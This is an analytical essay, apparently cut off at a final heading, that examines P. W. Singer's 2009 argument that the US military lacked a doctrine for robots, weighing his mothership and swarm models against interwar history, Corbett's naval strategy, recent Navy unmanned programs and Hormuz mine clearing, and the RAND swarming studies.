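# P. W. Singer on motherships, swarms and the doctrine of robotic warfare

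## Singer's claim that military robots had arrived without a doctrine

P. W. Singer is an American political scientist who writes about the future of war. His website (2026) lists a doctorate in government from Harvard and a senior fellowship at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He had already written books on private military companies and on child soldiers when he turned to robots. He spent almost four years on reading and interviews for *Wired for War* (2009), in which he argues, among other things, that the US military was buying robots faster than it was working out how to fight with them. He makes this argument in chapters 10 and 11, which cover revolutionary technologies and how armies might fight with robots. He also made it to an audience of officers in *Wired for War? Robots and Military Doctrine* (2009), an article he drew from the book for the journal Joint Force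 Quarterly.

Doctrine is a military's shared account of how its forces should be organized and used in war. An unmanned system is a vehicle or weapon with no person aboard, either steered remotely or acting partly on its own. Autonomy is the degree to which a machine chooses its own actions after a person has given it a task. A revolution in military affairs is a change in warfare large enough to make earlier ways of fighting obsolete, and writers usually credit it to a combination of new technology and new doctrine. Singer thought robots were bringing about such a revolution and that the specialists had missed it. He recalls a major Washington conference on the revolution in military affairs where nobody mentioned robots in several hours.

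Singer saw two doctrines starting to form. In the first, a crewed ship, submarine or aircraft serves as a mothership that carries, launches and directs unmanned systems. Control is centralized with people in one place, while firepower is dispersed over many. In the second, robots form a swarm. Each robot acts autonomously and coordinates with the others without a central controller, and their weapons converge on one place. For either idea to matter much, Singer first has to show that the military lacked a doctrine and that this was dangerous.

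### The evidence for a gap

US forces went into Iraq in 2003 with a handful of drones, and V Corps, a major Army formation, had only one. By the end of 2008 the American inventory held 5,331 unmanned aircraft, from the high-flying Global Hawk to the Raven, which a soldier launches by hand. On the ground, the military went from no robots in tactical use during the invasion to more than 12,000. The first armed ground robots also arrived in 2008.

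Singer's evidence that doctrine was missing is mostly testimony. Colonel Robert Bateman, who worked on the subject in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, saw "no guiding pattern, no guiding vision." An Army sergeant told Singer that his unit in Iraq received a Raven drone with no instructions on how, when or where to use it, or how it fitted into wider operations. The soldiers put an Arabic sticker on it promising a reward for its return, tried it out anyway, and lost it within days. Executives at iRobot, which made the PackBot ground robot, complained that the military still thought of robots as remote-control cars, and executives at Foster-Miller, another manufacturer, complained that nobody had planned for maintenance and supply. Singer also cites a survey in which researchers for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, asked officers about the future of robots in war. The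 officers ranked strategy and doctrine third from last among the matters to settle, ahead of rivalry between the services and the worries of allies.

This is fairly thin evidence for a claim about an entire military. The survey comes from a 2004 report on legged robots, so the officers answered before most of the 12,000 machines had arrived, and a low ranking might mean that they expected doctrine to be easy. The manufacturers wanted a customer with bigger plans. The Raven story shows a unit without training, but an army can fail to train a unit in a doctrine it already has. Bateman's complaint carries more weight because he was speaking about the military as a whole, and it was his job to look at it that way. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, reviewing the book for American Scientist (2009), called it largely an insider's critique and wished that Singer had talked to more critics from outside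 the military and its robotics suppliers. The doctrine argument has the same limitation, since Singer's sources want the military to use robots better and none of them doubts that the machines are worth building a doctrine around.

### Tanks, bombers and the Maginot Line

Singer used history to argue that the gap was dangerous. In the First World War, armies adopted machines that had been science fiction a few years earlier. The machines were unreliable, and in Singer's view they did not change the fundamentals of that war, but they were useful enough that armies had to work out what to do with them. Britain finished the war with a promising new weapon, the tank, but no settled idea of how to use it. Singer saw the United States in the same position in 2008, when it had slightly more ground robots in Iraq than Britain had tanks at the end of the war.

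Two decades of argument followed. Some officers wanted tanks to support the infantry, and others wanted to mass them in separate formations. Airmen disagreed over whether aircraft should bomb the enemy's homeland (the strategic role) or help troops at the front (the tactical role). Singer regards the choice between motherships and swarms as a similar dispute at a similarly early stage. He also cites older precedents, the naval theorists Mahan and Corbett for motherships and the horse archers of the steppe for swarms, but he relies mainly on the tank. In a talk on the book at the Carnegie Council, Singer (2009) said that the British and French used the tank first, but the Germans worked out how to use it better. Since 43 other countries were then working on military robots, an American lead in the technology did not guarantee a lasting advantage.

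Singer warns more sharply in the article that the US military might be on its way to building "the Maginot Line of the 21st century." The Maginot Line was the chain of fortifications that France built along its border with Germany, and the main German armored thrust went around it in 1940. Singer took the phrase from a 2002 article by John Gentry called "Doomed to Fail: America's Blind Faith in Military Technology." Singer's concern is the lack of a doctrine for using the machines, rather than the faith in them that Gentry criticizes in his title.

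In the book's opening pages, Singer says only that history offers patterns and lessons, not that it repeats itself. He also makes fun of military forecasters, especially Giulio Douhet, the Italian general who argued in 1921 that aircraft had made the rest of the armed forces unnecessary. In the article, he acknowledges that the American military could choose a doctrine that seems brilliant by the standards of the time but proves wrong, as Britain and France did between the wars.

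Singer uses Britain in 1918 and France in 1940 to argue for more attention to doctrine. Both examples support that argument, but they have opposite implications for how soon an army should commit to a doctrine. Britain had a weapon and no doctrine, so an army that fears ending up in its position should choose quickly. France had a doctrine that it believed in and had spent heavily on, and that doctrine failed in the war that came. An army that fears this outcome should keep its options open for as long as it can.

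### What the fall of France can prove

Three years before Singer's book, Carl Conetta of the Project on Defense Alternatives studied the same history for lessons the Pentagon could use. Some of the findings in his *We Can See Clearly Now* (2006) give Singer's claim considerable support. France had more tanks than Germany sent west in 1940, and many of them were as good. Its artillery was larger and better, and between the wars it spent a greater share of its national product on defense than any other power. The Germans combined tanks, aircraft and radio in a way the French did not, and won in weeks. Because the two sides' equipment was so evenly matched, something else must explain much of the result.

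But France and Germany differed in more than doctrine. The original German plan was conservative, and the Germans dropped it only because the Belgians obtained a copy. Hitler then pushed through a bolder plan that most of the German general staff did not expect to work so well. The French sent most of their mobile divisions forward into Belgium and the Netherlands, where the Germans trapped them. Conetta thinks a strong reserve behind the line might have been enough to spoil the attack. The Maginot Line took about 20 percent of French defense spending and held along most of its length; its designers had meant it to work with mobile forces. France's economy was also about a third the size of Germany's.

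France also had no settled German model to copy. The Germans were still revising their armored divisions in the light of combat, so the force that crossed France in May 1940 had not existed six months earlier. The best-known French alternative was Charles de Gaulle's proposal for divisions nearly twice as heavy in tanks as the German ones. France had the resources for two or three, and Conetta expects they would have been slow and unwieldy. Method also mattered in the French defense south of Amiens in June 1940, though it was a method for old weapons. An ordinary infantry division with almost no tanks or aircraft held up three reinforced German divisions for two days from well-prepared positions in depth.

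The French air force is the most awkward case for Singer's argument, because its officers argued about doctrine constantly. Many airmen, including the service's leading officers, wanted strategic bombing, as advocated by Douhet, a forecaster Singer mocks. The army wanted support on the battlefield. Both visions of the future were plausible, but the struggle between the two camps wrecked the service. Control of the air ministry passed back and forth between them, purges removed more than half of the officers, and new aircraft sat in crates. France had 4,360 modern military aircraft worldwide, yet the French, British, Belgians and Dutch together flew only 1,610 combat aircraft in the theater against 3,270 German ones.

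The interwar story shows that doctrine can decide who gains from a technology, as it probably did to a large extent in 1940. It does not show that doctrine always decides this, or that anyone can identify the right doctrine before a war. The German method that beat France fell short in Russia, where the Red Army developed its own version and used it defensively at Kursk in 1943. A Lawfare review of Andrew Krepinevich's work on military revolutions describes this as the normal pattern, in which rivals copy the weapons and tactics and the advantage disappears. Conetta recommends experimenting widely, building prototypes and avoiding heavy commitments while the uncertainty lasts, which fits Singer's diagnosis better than Singer's own sense of urgency does.

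Singer's emphasis on method still has supporters. In *The Illusion of the Drone Dome*, Rivero (2026) examines how ground troops might advance under the drones that now watch and strike across much of the Ukrainian battlefield. His answer depends more on how an army fights than on its equipment. He draws on the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who argues that troops who use cover, dispersion, suppressing fire and combined arms can survive modern firepower and advance through it. Biddle's claim is broader than Singer's and does not depend on a revolution in warfare.

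### A different lesson from 1914–18

Singer begins his analogy at the end of the First World War, when armies had the tank but had not yet worked out how to use it. George Dougherty starts earlier and reaches a different conclusion. In his October 2026 essay for War on the Rocks, *Achieving Breakthrough*, he recalls that when machine guns and heavy artillery defeated the old infantry and cavalry attacks, all sides concluded that they needed more of the new firepower. They steadily improved their use of it, developing the creeping barrage, a curtain of shellfire that moved forward ahead of the infantry, and the short, intense hurricane bombardment. They followed the maxim that artillery conquers and infantry occupies.

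Dougherty considers this a mistake, and he thinks armies are about to repeat it. *Maneuver in the Robotic Age* (Dougherty and Wiley, 2026), an interview about the essay, discusses why building more drones to clear a path for tanks would be the same mistake. He wants new robotic machines, and new units built around them, that would restore movement as the tank did when it replaced the horse. He has some recent evidence that the old platforms are vulnerable, since Ukrainian drone crews have beaten front-line NATO armored units in exercises.

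Dougherty's generals spent years refining doctrine around the wrong equipment, and better thinking about artillery would not have given them a tank. Singer's Britain had the tank but lacked the doctrine to use it well. The two accounts could describe successive stages of one process. If so, whether Singer was right to call for doctrine depends on which stage robots had reached in 2009. He was right if the Raven and the PackBot were comparable to early tanks, but if they were closer to improved artillery, a doctrine built on them would have become outdated. Historical parallels can't settle this, because people choose the parallel after deciding what kind of machine they are looking at.

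Singer says that the new weapons did not change the fundamentals of the First World War, but The Strategy Bridge's *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future* treats 1914–18 as a revolution that made almost all earlier doctrine for large land and naval operations obsolete. On that view, armies did much of their rethinking while fighting, and there may be no quiet period in which to prepare.

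### Whether the Pentagon really lacked ideas

Singer describes a military that bought robots before thinking through how to use them. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald offer a competing account in *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), where they ask why the US arsenal of unmanned systems came to consist so largely of remotely controlled aircraft. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of the book, they argue that beliefs and identities shaped what the services were willing to buy. One belief was that technology advances in leaps and rewards whoever moves first. Another was that the American public will not tolerate casualties, so removing people from the battlefield gives political leaders more freedom to act. Each service also wanted to protect its own identity. Vietnam, the end of the Cold War and the attacks of September 11 gave advocates of particular machines opportunities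 to promote them.

If Schneider and Macdonald are right, the Pentagon of 2008 strongly preferred precise, remotely flown aircraft that kept Americans out of danger, and it bought accordingly, but it had no explicit doctrine that anyone could have argued with. Their account also applies to Singer's kind of reasoning. According to Wes Hutto's review for Air University, they describe advocates who win support for a technology with compelling analogies, and they give a central place to Andrew Marshall's Office of Net Assessment, the center of belief in military revolutions. Bateman, Singer's best witness, worked there. Singer does not fully share that belief, since he denies that first movers keep their lead, but comparing robots to the tank was not a neutral observation in an office where the belief was so strong.

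The reviewers question the causal explanation. Hutto finds it ambiguous because the advocates succeed only when a war happens to suit their machine, so the wars may explain most of their success. Robert Coventry's review (2026) in the CIA's journal Studies in Intelligence objects that the book barely discusses the CIA, which pioneered long-range unmanned reconnaissance, including the Predator drone. The book should have tested its theory about the identities of the armed services against that case.

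The results Schneider and Macdonald describe, though, come close to vindicating Singer's warning about brilliant choices. The Predator and its successor, the Reaper, looked like a triumph for years. Schneider and Macdonald judge the American drone arsenal poorly suited to a war like Ukraine's, where large numbers of cheap machines have the advantage. In their podcast, *The Future Hands shaping the US's Unmanned Arsenal*, they also describe Navy programs that suffer from unclear missions or too many of them. One was the X-47, an unmanned aircraft on which the Navy spent $1.4 billion before canceling it in 2016. Singer had described much the same failure in 2009, when he wrote about machines that lacked a clear use.

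Writers still use the tank comparison. *Achtung Swarm*, a 2025 article from Marine Corps University, likens current drones to the tanks and aircraft of the First World War, which armies also used singly or in small groups, and proposes massing drones. Singer's own argument has changed somewhat. In June 2025 he and Robert Neller, a retired general and former commandant of the Marine Corps, wrote *For 250 years, it's been 'change or lose' for our military* for Defense One. They still argue from history and warn that a military afraid to change will lose, but their examples are Yorktown, D-Day and the drone attack that Ukraine had just made on Russia's bombers. The essay does not mention tanks or the interwar debates, nor does it use the word doctrine. Most of it concerns recruitment, training and supply. They write that Ukraine would build, buy and use more than 4 million drones that year,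 and that the US military was behind by orders of magnitude. In 2009 Singer had worried that the Pentagon was buying robots without knowing what to do with them, and by 2025 he also thought it was buying far too few.

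## The mothership: dispersed robots under central control

The mothership required less advanced technology than Singer's other doctrine, the swarm. People would make all the decisions, the robots would need little judgment of their own, and the Navy could start with ships it already owned or had on order. Singer thought the Navy was moving toward this model, without quite realizing it, because the sea was becoming more dangerous for crewed warships.

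Singer compares the just under 300 ships in the American fleet with the more than 75,000 antiship missiles held by 70 countries. The danger grows close to shore, where small motorboats, like the one that attacked the destroyer USS Cole, can hide in ordinary traffic and quiet diesel submarines among the currents. More than 300 kinds of sea mine are on the market, some with motors that let them move. A navy with a few large, expensive ships loses a great deal each time one of these cheap weapons gets through.

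The mothership's crew stays at a distance and sends machines ahead. A naval officer compared robotic mini-subs to whiskers. The mini-subs also allow tactics that a crew would rarely risk. Active sonar finds a silent submarine by sending out a pulse and listening for the echo, but the pulse reveals the sender's position to everyone nearby, so crewed submarines mostly listen. A robot can send pulses freely, because an enemy that fires at it reveals its own position and kills nobody.

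Singer also writes that a submarine with a dozen mini-subs could search an area the size of the Persian Gulf in a little over a day. This looks far too optimistic. The Gulf covers about 250,000 square kilometers, so each mini-sub would have to search roughly 800 square kilometers an hour. At 10 kilometers an hour, it would need to detect submarines across a strip 80 kilometers wide. A dozen mini-subs can search more water than one, but how much more depends on their speed and sonar range, neither of which Singer gives.

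### From the littoral combat ship to the C-130

Singer's main example is the littoral combat ship, a small, fast warship for coastal waters. The prototype needed about a quarter of its predecessor's crew, and some of its support staff worked at computers ashore. Its robots and their control stations came in interchangeable modules. The ship could carry mini-subs to hunt mines, motorboats to inspect vessels in a harbor, or drones to patrol a wider area. The operators would come and go with their module.

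Older ships could change roles too. At the time, the Navy planned to put up to 12 unmanned aircraft on each carrier. In a 2006 wargame against an opponent resembling China, Navy planners kept only 12 crewed aircraft and loaded 84 unmanned ones, which take up less deck space and can fly farther and for longer. This reportedly tripled the carrier's strike power. The result, which Singer took from an article in Jane's International Defence Review, depends on the planners' assumptions about the aircraft, since no unmanned jet had yet landed on a carrier.

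The submarine example had at least been tested. In 2007 an attack submarine launched a small robotic submarine through a torpedo tube. The robot carried out its mission and came back, and a mechanical arm pulled it into the tube so that the crew could download its data and refuel it. Singer quotes "one report" that called this a critical step for the Navy, but the report is a Boeing press release announcing the company's own success.

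Cargo ships and planes can also serve as motherships. The Navy was considering seabases, large container ships that would act as floating harbors where foreign governments would not host American bases. These ships would be slow and easy to find, so under a plan called Sea Sentry each would carry unmanned boats, aircraft and mini-subs to protect it. Planners had similar ideas for oil tankers and rigs. A company in Ohio had adapted a C-130 cargo plane to launch drones and take them back into its cargo bay in flight.

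General Ronald Keys, the Air Force's chief of air combat, described how an operator might direct such a force. When an enemy air defense system appears on the screen, the operator clicks on the icon of an unmanned aircraft, drags it to the target and clicks again. The aircraft flies there and "jams it, blows it up, or whatever." The operator chooses the target, the aircraft and the moment. The aircraft flies itself there and carries out the task, which takes more autonomy than a remote-controlled plane has but much less than deciding what to attack. Keys doesn't specify who chooses between jamming the site and destroying it. If the aircraft chooses, it has more autonomy than Singer's account of the model implies.

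Central control appeals to commanders because it is always clear who gave an order, and the robots do what they are told when they are told. But the whole system depends on the link between the ship and its robots.

### What Corbett wrote about dispersal

Singer expected motherships to change how navies arrange their fleets, and cited a 2003 RAND study that compared the change to the arrival of aircraft carriers. For much of the twentieth century the US Navy followed Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American admiral who taught that great battles between concentrated fleets decide wars at sea. Motherships and their robots would instead form many small groups, often close to shore. Singer thought Julian Corbett, a British historian of the same era, was a better guide to such a fleet. In Singer's summary, Corbett argued that a weaker enemy will avoid a massed fleet and attack wherever it is absent.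 He concluded that a navy should spread out to protect shipping, block supply routes and threaten the enemy in many places.

Singer quotes Corbett from a reference companion to military history and also cites Wikipedia. Corbett's own book, *Some Principles of Maritime Strategy* (1911), supports much of the summary. Corbett writes that a fleet gives up concealment once it masses, and that an enemy facing a fleet too strong to fight usually scatters and raids.

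But Corbett was not against concentration. He complained that a long peace had turned the word into a "shibboleth," so that people saw any division of a fleet as bad leadership. He used the word for ships spread around a center, far enough apart to cover a wide area and close enough to come together quickly. He quotes Mahan as his authority for this view, who wrote that a concentrated fleet should not be "huddled together like a drove of sheep." The two men were much closer on this point than Singer suggests.

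Corbett, too, still believed in the big battle. His main example was 1805, when British squadrons stretched from the North Sea to the Mediterranean. He argued that Britain needed a decisive victory but could not get one while the French stayed divided among their ports. The dispersed British squadrons tempted Napoleon to gather his fleet, which gave Britain its chance.

Corbett is also hard to apply to robots because his scattered squadrons had admirals who could use their own judgment. In 1782, the government hoped that Lord Howe would attack Dutch trade from the North Sea, but he declined to detach ships for it because he might have to move west at short notice. The captains in a fleet of motherships could use their judgment in the same way, but the robots around each mothership wait for its orders. Corbett's book is a good argument for spreading out the crewed ships, but it supports controlling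 every robot from one of them much less.

The Navy has since adopted dispersal as a goal. *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes the Navy's plan to move from the closely knit battle groups it has used since the Second World War toward a mix of large traditional ships and many smaller, scattered systems, including robots. GAO also found that several decades of research had led to few acquisition programs. Leaders and priorities kept changing, and robots had to compete for money with ships, submarines and carriers.

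### The littoral combat ship and the mines at Hormuz

Little remains of the exchangeable modules. DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, a fiscal 2025 assessment by the Pentagon's testing office, lists two, and the Navy plans to deploy each on only one of the ship's two versions. The Navy dropped a third module, for hunting submarines, in fiscal 2022. The surface combat module consists of guns, missiles, a crewed helicopter and inflatable boats, so only the mine-hunting module still makes the ship a mothership in Singer's sense. Hunterbrook's *Demining Hormuz* describes even that module as largely fixed on the ships that carry it.

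The mine-hunting ships operate much as Singer described. The ship waits outside the minefield and sends in an unmanned boat. According to Naval News' *Unproven Littoral Combat Ships are replacing retired MCM ships in Bahrain*, the boat carries either a sonar that finds mines or a sweeping system that sets them off. A crewed helicopter carries the other equipment, including a laser for spotting mines.

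In practice, the link to the ship has been a serious constraint. According to Military Times (2026), the ship must keep its unmanned boat in line of sight while staying clear of the mines itself, so the boat cannot go far into the mined area. A 2022 test report found the sweeping system available only 29 percent of the time. Ethan Connell, a researcher at George Mason University, told the paper that preparing for a mission takes nearly six hours and that one failed crane, lift or tow hook can stop the operation. He said that in tests in clear water off California, the equipment missed some mines and reported others that were not there.

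Even so, the Navy declared the module ready for use in 2023, and in 2025 three of the ships replaced four old minesweepers in the Gulf. DOT&E says it still cannot determine whether the module is effective because the Navy has not provided enough data. Some former skeptics are more hopeful. Mike Sparks, a retired captain who commanded one of the old minesweepers, told Military Times that people had doubted his ship too and that he expects the new technology to succeed.

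The war with Iran that began in February 2026 could have settled the matter. Iran reportedly started laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz in March, but by then two of the three ships had left for Malaysia (The Maritime Executive, 2026) and the third was in the Indian Ocean. In April the defense analyst Bryan Clark told a conference that in wargames, unmanned systems cleared the strait within weeks if they could work undisturbed (Dee, 2026, *Unmanned MCM systems could help clear mines in the Strait of Hormuz*).

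Clearing the mines from the Strait of Hormuz took about four months. Slayton (2026), in *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says*, reports that divers and Navy SEALs led the work with help from aircraft, and does not list the littoral combat ship among the forces involved. Stephen (2026), in *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz*, citing the Financial Times, reports that unmanned boats and underwater craft searched the seabed with sonar. When they found a suspected mine, divers could go out in an inflatable boat and attach an explosive charge, or a robotic craft could destroy it.

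So people still went into the minefield, although the robots did the searching. It is hard to tell how demanding the job was, because the International Maritime Organization put the number of mines at about 80, the Financial Times found only one confirmed sighting, and the US military did not say how many it had removed. Other navies are trying the same idea with different ships. *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape* (Schuler, 2026) describes how Britain sent a mine-disposal drone system aboard the crewed support ship RFA Lyme Bay.

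### Transporting drones and commanding them

The Navy never built the air wing from the 2006 wargame. Its X-47B landed on a carrier in 2013, but the Navy later canceled that program and turned to an unmanned tanker, the MQ-25. Strike drones for carriers were still only concept studies in February 2026, when a blog post, *Commanding the Swarm* (2026), named four companies with contracts for that work. The ship would carry these drones, but much of the command would move to the crews of fighters, who would direct them in the air.

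Recovering drones in flight proved harder than Singer's C-130 example suggests. DARPA's Gremlins program failed several times before a C-130 caught one of its X-61 drones in 2021, in near-ideal test conditions. Liu Fan and Liu Han report this in *无人机母机* ("Drone motherships"), a July 2026 article on 中国军网, the Chinese military's news site. They expect jamming, bad weather and battle damage to make recovery much less likely in war, and they conclude that nobody yet has a system that would work reliably in combat.

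Their article uses the word "mothership" mainly for unmanned aircraft that carry, release, control and recover smaller ones. Ukraine has produced several, including the Gara Neith and the Dovbush T10, by quickly and cheaply converting existing aircraft. The Gara Neith has rotors and can work in tight spaces such as city streets, while larger fixed-wing carriers, such as Turkey's Aksungur and the American MQ-20 Avenger, fly farther and carry more. China has built carriers with and without crews. The Sichuan, an amphibious assault ship launched in December 2024, has a catapult that can launch fixed-wing drones. The Jiu Tian, a large unmanned aircraft designed to release smaller ones, first flew a year later.

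The word "mothership" now covers machines that do different jobs. The trucks that brought Ukrainian drones close to Russia's bomber bases in June 2025 only transported them. A flying carrier can also relay radio signals, which lets a distant pilot steer a small drone well beyond its normal range. The Chinese authors expect carriers to become command posts as well. Singer's model requires people aboard to give the orders. If the carrier has no crew, either people elsewhere give the orders and depend on one more radio link, or the carrier directs the drones itself. Singer's comparison does not allow for the second case, in which control is central but no person exercises it.

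An uncrewed carrier is still expensive to lose. 中国军网 puts the price of one MQ-20 at more than $10 million, and estimates that with dozens of small attack drones aboard it would be worth as much as a light fighter. If an enemy shoots it down before it releases them, the drones are lost too. 中国军网 also finds that armed forces still base their doctrine and training on crewed aircraft or single drones, a complaint similar to Singer's in 2009.

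### A commander for the robots

The Navy's largest early trial of unmanned vessels took place in the Middle East, where the Fifth Fleet set up Task Force 59 in 2021. By May 2022 the vessels had sailed for more than 10,000 hours, according to NAVCENT's *Fifth Fleet Commander Explains the Role of Unmanned, A.I. in Middle East* (2022). The fleet's commander, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, wanted to build an international fleet of unmanned vessels. Galdorisi's *Exercise Digital Horizon* describes the three-week event that ended the 2022 exercises. Four years later Cooper, by then head of US Central Command, announced that the routes through Hormuz were clear.

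Singer wrote about the Fifth Fleet's tests in "Tests in Fifth Fleet a Bridge to Future," which appeared in the naval journal Proceedings in July 2022 and is included in *Future of War and Tech*, a list of his articles. Thousands of hours at sea are good evidence that the vessels can keep running, but not that they can fight or that anyone has worked out how a fleet should use them.

In February 2026 the head of the Navy, Admiral Daryl Caudle, told DefenseScoop (2026) that the hard part was combining robotic systems into something regional commanders could request to solve a particular problem, not getting the systems. The Australian Naval Institute's *Managing the US robotic fleet* (2026), drawing on a report by USNI News, explains that the Navy wants to use such combinations in what it calls a hedge force, a mixture of crewed and unmanned units suited to a particular region.

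Caudle's proposed solution is a commander just for robotic systems. The Navy now organizes its robots by where they operate, with separate arrangements for air and undersea robots. The new commander would direct all of them together to achieve what the carrier strike group's commander wants, according to Breaking Defense (2026). This would keep control central without tying it to the ship that carries the robots. Seventeen years after Singer's article, Caudle admitted that the Navy was "not there yet," and told Ceder (2026) that discussion of the idea had begun only in the previous two weeks. In April, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Caudle was also considering a development center for robotic warfare.

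The Navy is still interested in motherships. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that it is considering sending small unmanned reconnaissance boats out with littoral combat ships, which would launch and recover them. Caudle has hinted that the planned FF(X) frigate's first job may be to command robotic systems, according to Defense Daily's *Caudle*. The frigate's design comes from a Coast Guard cutter.

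## The swarm: simple robots that coordinate themselves

In Singer's second doctrine, the swarm, robots coordinate themselves, so no operator clicks on a target and sends a robot to it. He compares the robots to wolves on a hunt. Each wolf decides for itself what to do and is weak alone, but the pack is dangerous.

The military idea is older than his article. In 1993, John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the armed forces, began arguing that the information revolution favored organizations built as networks. By 1997 they wanted the Army to replace its doctrine, AirLand Battle, with one they called BattleSwarm. Precision weapons can destroy almost any force that stays massed. Scattered units are harder to hit, and if they can find an enemy and converge quickly, they can still strike with combined strength before scattering again.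 Arquilla and Ronfeldt called this "pulsing."

Arquilla and Ronfeldt (2000), in *Swarming and the Future of Conflict*, proposed reorganizing forces into small pods and clusters that could swarm. They described swarming as "a deliberately structured, coordinated, strategic way to strike from all directions," and thought its main aim might be to break up an enemy's cohesion more than to destroy its forces. An essay in War on the Rocks later drew on their work to present swarming as the successor to melee, mass and maneuver. Arquilla and Ronfeldt wanted a new balance between central control and connectivity, the links among the units. Singer goes further, since his swarm has no central controller.

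### Three rules for a flock

Hundreds of birds can turn together without a leader and without colliding. Craig Reynolds, a computer researcher, reproduced this with simulated birds that he called boids. Each boid follows three rules, which Singer takes from an Army report:

- Separation: avoid getting too close to any object, including another boid.
- Alignment: try to match the speed and direction of nearby boids.
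- Cohesion: head for the apparent center of the nearby boids.

A boid keeps comparing its position and velocity with those of its neighbors. Alignment pulls its velocity toward their average velocity, cohesion pulls it toward their average position, and separation pushes it away from any boid that is too close. If a boid at the edge of the flock swerves to avoid a tree, its neighbors turn to match it, their neighbors turn to match them, and the turn spreads through the flock, although most of the boids never come near the tree. No boid needs information about the whole flock. The effect was realistic enough that *Batman Returns* used it for its bats.

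People sometimes coordinate in a similar way. In *Swarming Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a monograph for the US Army's staff college, Benson (2018) gives the example of New York City's food supply. Nobody runs it, but food reaches the city because many people respond to the demand they see.

Reynolds's flocking rules keep the group together, but they don't direct it to a particular place or target. Singer would add a list of targets with point values, so that a robot chooses an enemy tank over an enemy outhouse. The robots also need some way to divide the targets among themselves, or they may all go after the same tank.

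### Weapons that share what they find

Singer found a method for this in a study of "proliferated autonomous weapons," or PRAWNs. His text credits the study to the Santa Fe Institute, but his footnote correctly cites a RAND briefing. Stanley, Kvitky and Frelinger (1998) developed the idea in *Proliferated Autonomous Weapons*, as part of a larger RAND project for the Air Force on new ways to attack ground targets. A library catalog lists the briefing under Frelinger, Kvitky and Stanley, and names RAND and the Air Force as the organizations behind it, with no mention of the Santa Fe Institute.

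The weapons spread out and search almost at random, as ants do when they look for food. Each carries a simple sensor and a program that recognizes targets. When one finds a target, it alerts others by radio or infrared, and they converge. Each weapon also tracks how many others are attacking the same target. If there are already enough, it moves on to keep searching.

Suppose there are twelve weapons and the rule allows four to a target. Four go after the first tank they find, and the other eight keep looking. If the tank's defenders shoot down two of the four, the count falls to two, so any weapons nearby can take the empty places. No commander has to notice the loss or send replacements.

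Stanley and colleagues list this ability to adapt to losses among the possible benefits. They also expect the weapons to manage with poorer sensors and cope better with errors in a target's reported location, because the weapons can correct one another's information. Each could therefore be less capable than the weapons then in development. Singer writes that they would need less artificial intelligence than systems already on the market in 2009. He imagines a soldier releasing a swarm of tiny robots into a building, where a single PackBot would have to go from room to room.

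Stanley and colleagues say that cooperation should also help when the weapons cannot identify an object with certainty. This seems plausible if several weapons view the object from different angles. Cooperation would help less if they all use the same recognition program and the program is wrong, because they could all mistake a school bus for a target and converge on it.

### What the commander gives up

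Singer sees the swarm's great advantage as giving an enemy nothing vital to hit. If a mothership's crew loses a robot with a particular job, that job may go undone. In a swarm, many robots work in parallel, and there is no single chain of command, supply line or communications link to cut. Singer likens attacking one to going after bees with a sword. The robots also keep reacting to events and to one another, so an enemy can't easily predict what they will do.

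Singer admits that the swarm's own commander can't predict its behavior either, and that it may not act exactly where and when the commander wants. The commander can set the objectives, limit how far apart the robots may cooperate, hold some in reserve and change the point values as the battle develops. Beyond that, Arquilla told an interviewer, commanders should "basically stay the hell out of the way of the swarm." A Marine general told Singer that this kind of decision-making was contrary to the American way of war, but that it worked.

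The instructions therefore have to anticipate problems. A commander who wants to capture a bridge intact has to specify that before the robots find a tank on it. Under the mothership model, an operator could notice the problem when it arose.

Jamming across a whole area could also disrupt a swarm by breaking many links at once, even though there is no single link to cut. Arquilla and Ronfeldt consider secure flows of information a necessary condition for swarming, and PRAWNs outperform separate weapons only because they communicate. Robots that can see their neighbors might still flock, as boids do, but they could no longer report targets to distant members or count how many weapons were attacking each target.

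A swarm without a leader can still be predictable. An enemy who learns that the robots always favor the target with the most points can put out a decoy. Human swarms have fallen for similar tricks. At Khambula in 1879, British troops provoked one wing of a Zulu army into attacking before the rest was ready, and won.

### The claim that swarms won 61 percent of battles

Singer supports the doctrine with a RAND study of historical battles. He writes that the side using swarm tactics won 61 percent of them. The study is Sean Edwards's doctoral dissertation, *Swarming and the Future of Warfare*, which RAND published in 2005. Edwards examined 23 battles and campaigns, from Alexander the Great's fights against Scythian horse archers in 329 BC to Baghdad in 2003, and counted 14 as victories for the swarming side.

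That is 61 percent, but it is not an estimate of how often swarming works, because Edwards picked his cases to compare the conditions in which swarms win and lose. He left out the Aztecs' attacks on Cortés because little could be learned from very primitive swarms that always failed. He also left out Little Bighorn, where the Sioux had overwhelming numbers and Custer led badly. Where the same kinds of opponents had fought more than once, he tried to balance victories with defeats, and four such pairs account for four wins and four losses in the total. He names seven more cases he would have added if he had had time.

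Edwards's results also depend on how he scored the battles. He judged them by their strategic outcome, so the 1993 battle in Mogadishu counts as a win for the Somali militia. The Americans completed their mission, with 18 dead against 500 or more Somalis, but Washington then withdrew its troops. At Ayn Jalut in 1260, both armies consisted largely of horse archers. Edwards treated the Mongols as the swarm, so their loss counts as a defeat for swarming.

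Singer seems to have misread one of Edwards's figures. He writes that 40 percent of the swarms' victories took place in cities, and suggests that this success may explain why insurgents fight this way. The swarms won two of the five urban battles Edwards lists, or 40 percent, compared with 12 of the 18 cases elsewhere. Only two of their 14 victories took place in cities. The insurgents did somewhat better in the fighting itself, since Edwards credits the Chechens with tactical success in all three battles for Grozny.

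All these figures depend on a broad definition. Edwards defines swarming as an attack in which several units converge on a target from several directions. The definition does not specify who gives the orders. It covers Napoleon's encirclement of an Austrian army at Ulm in 1805 and the Battle of Britain, in which commanders on the ground chose which German raids the British fighters would meet.

### Who commanded the horse archers and the wolfpacks

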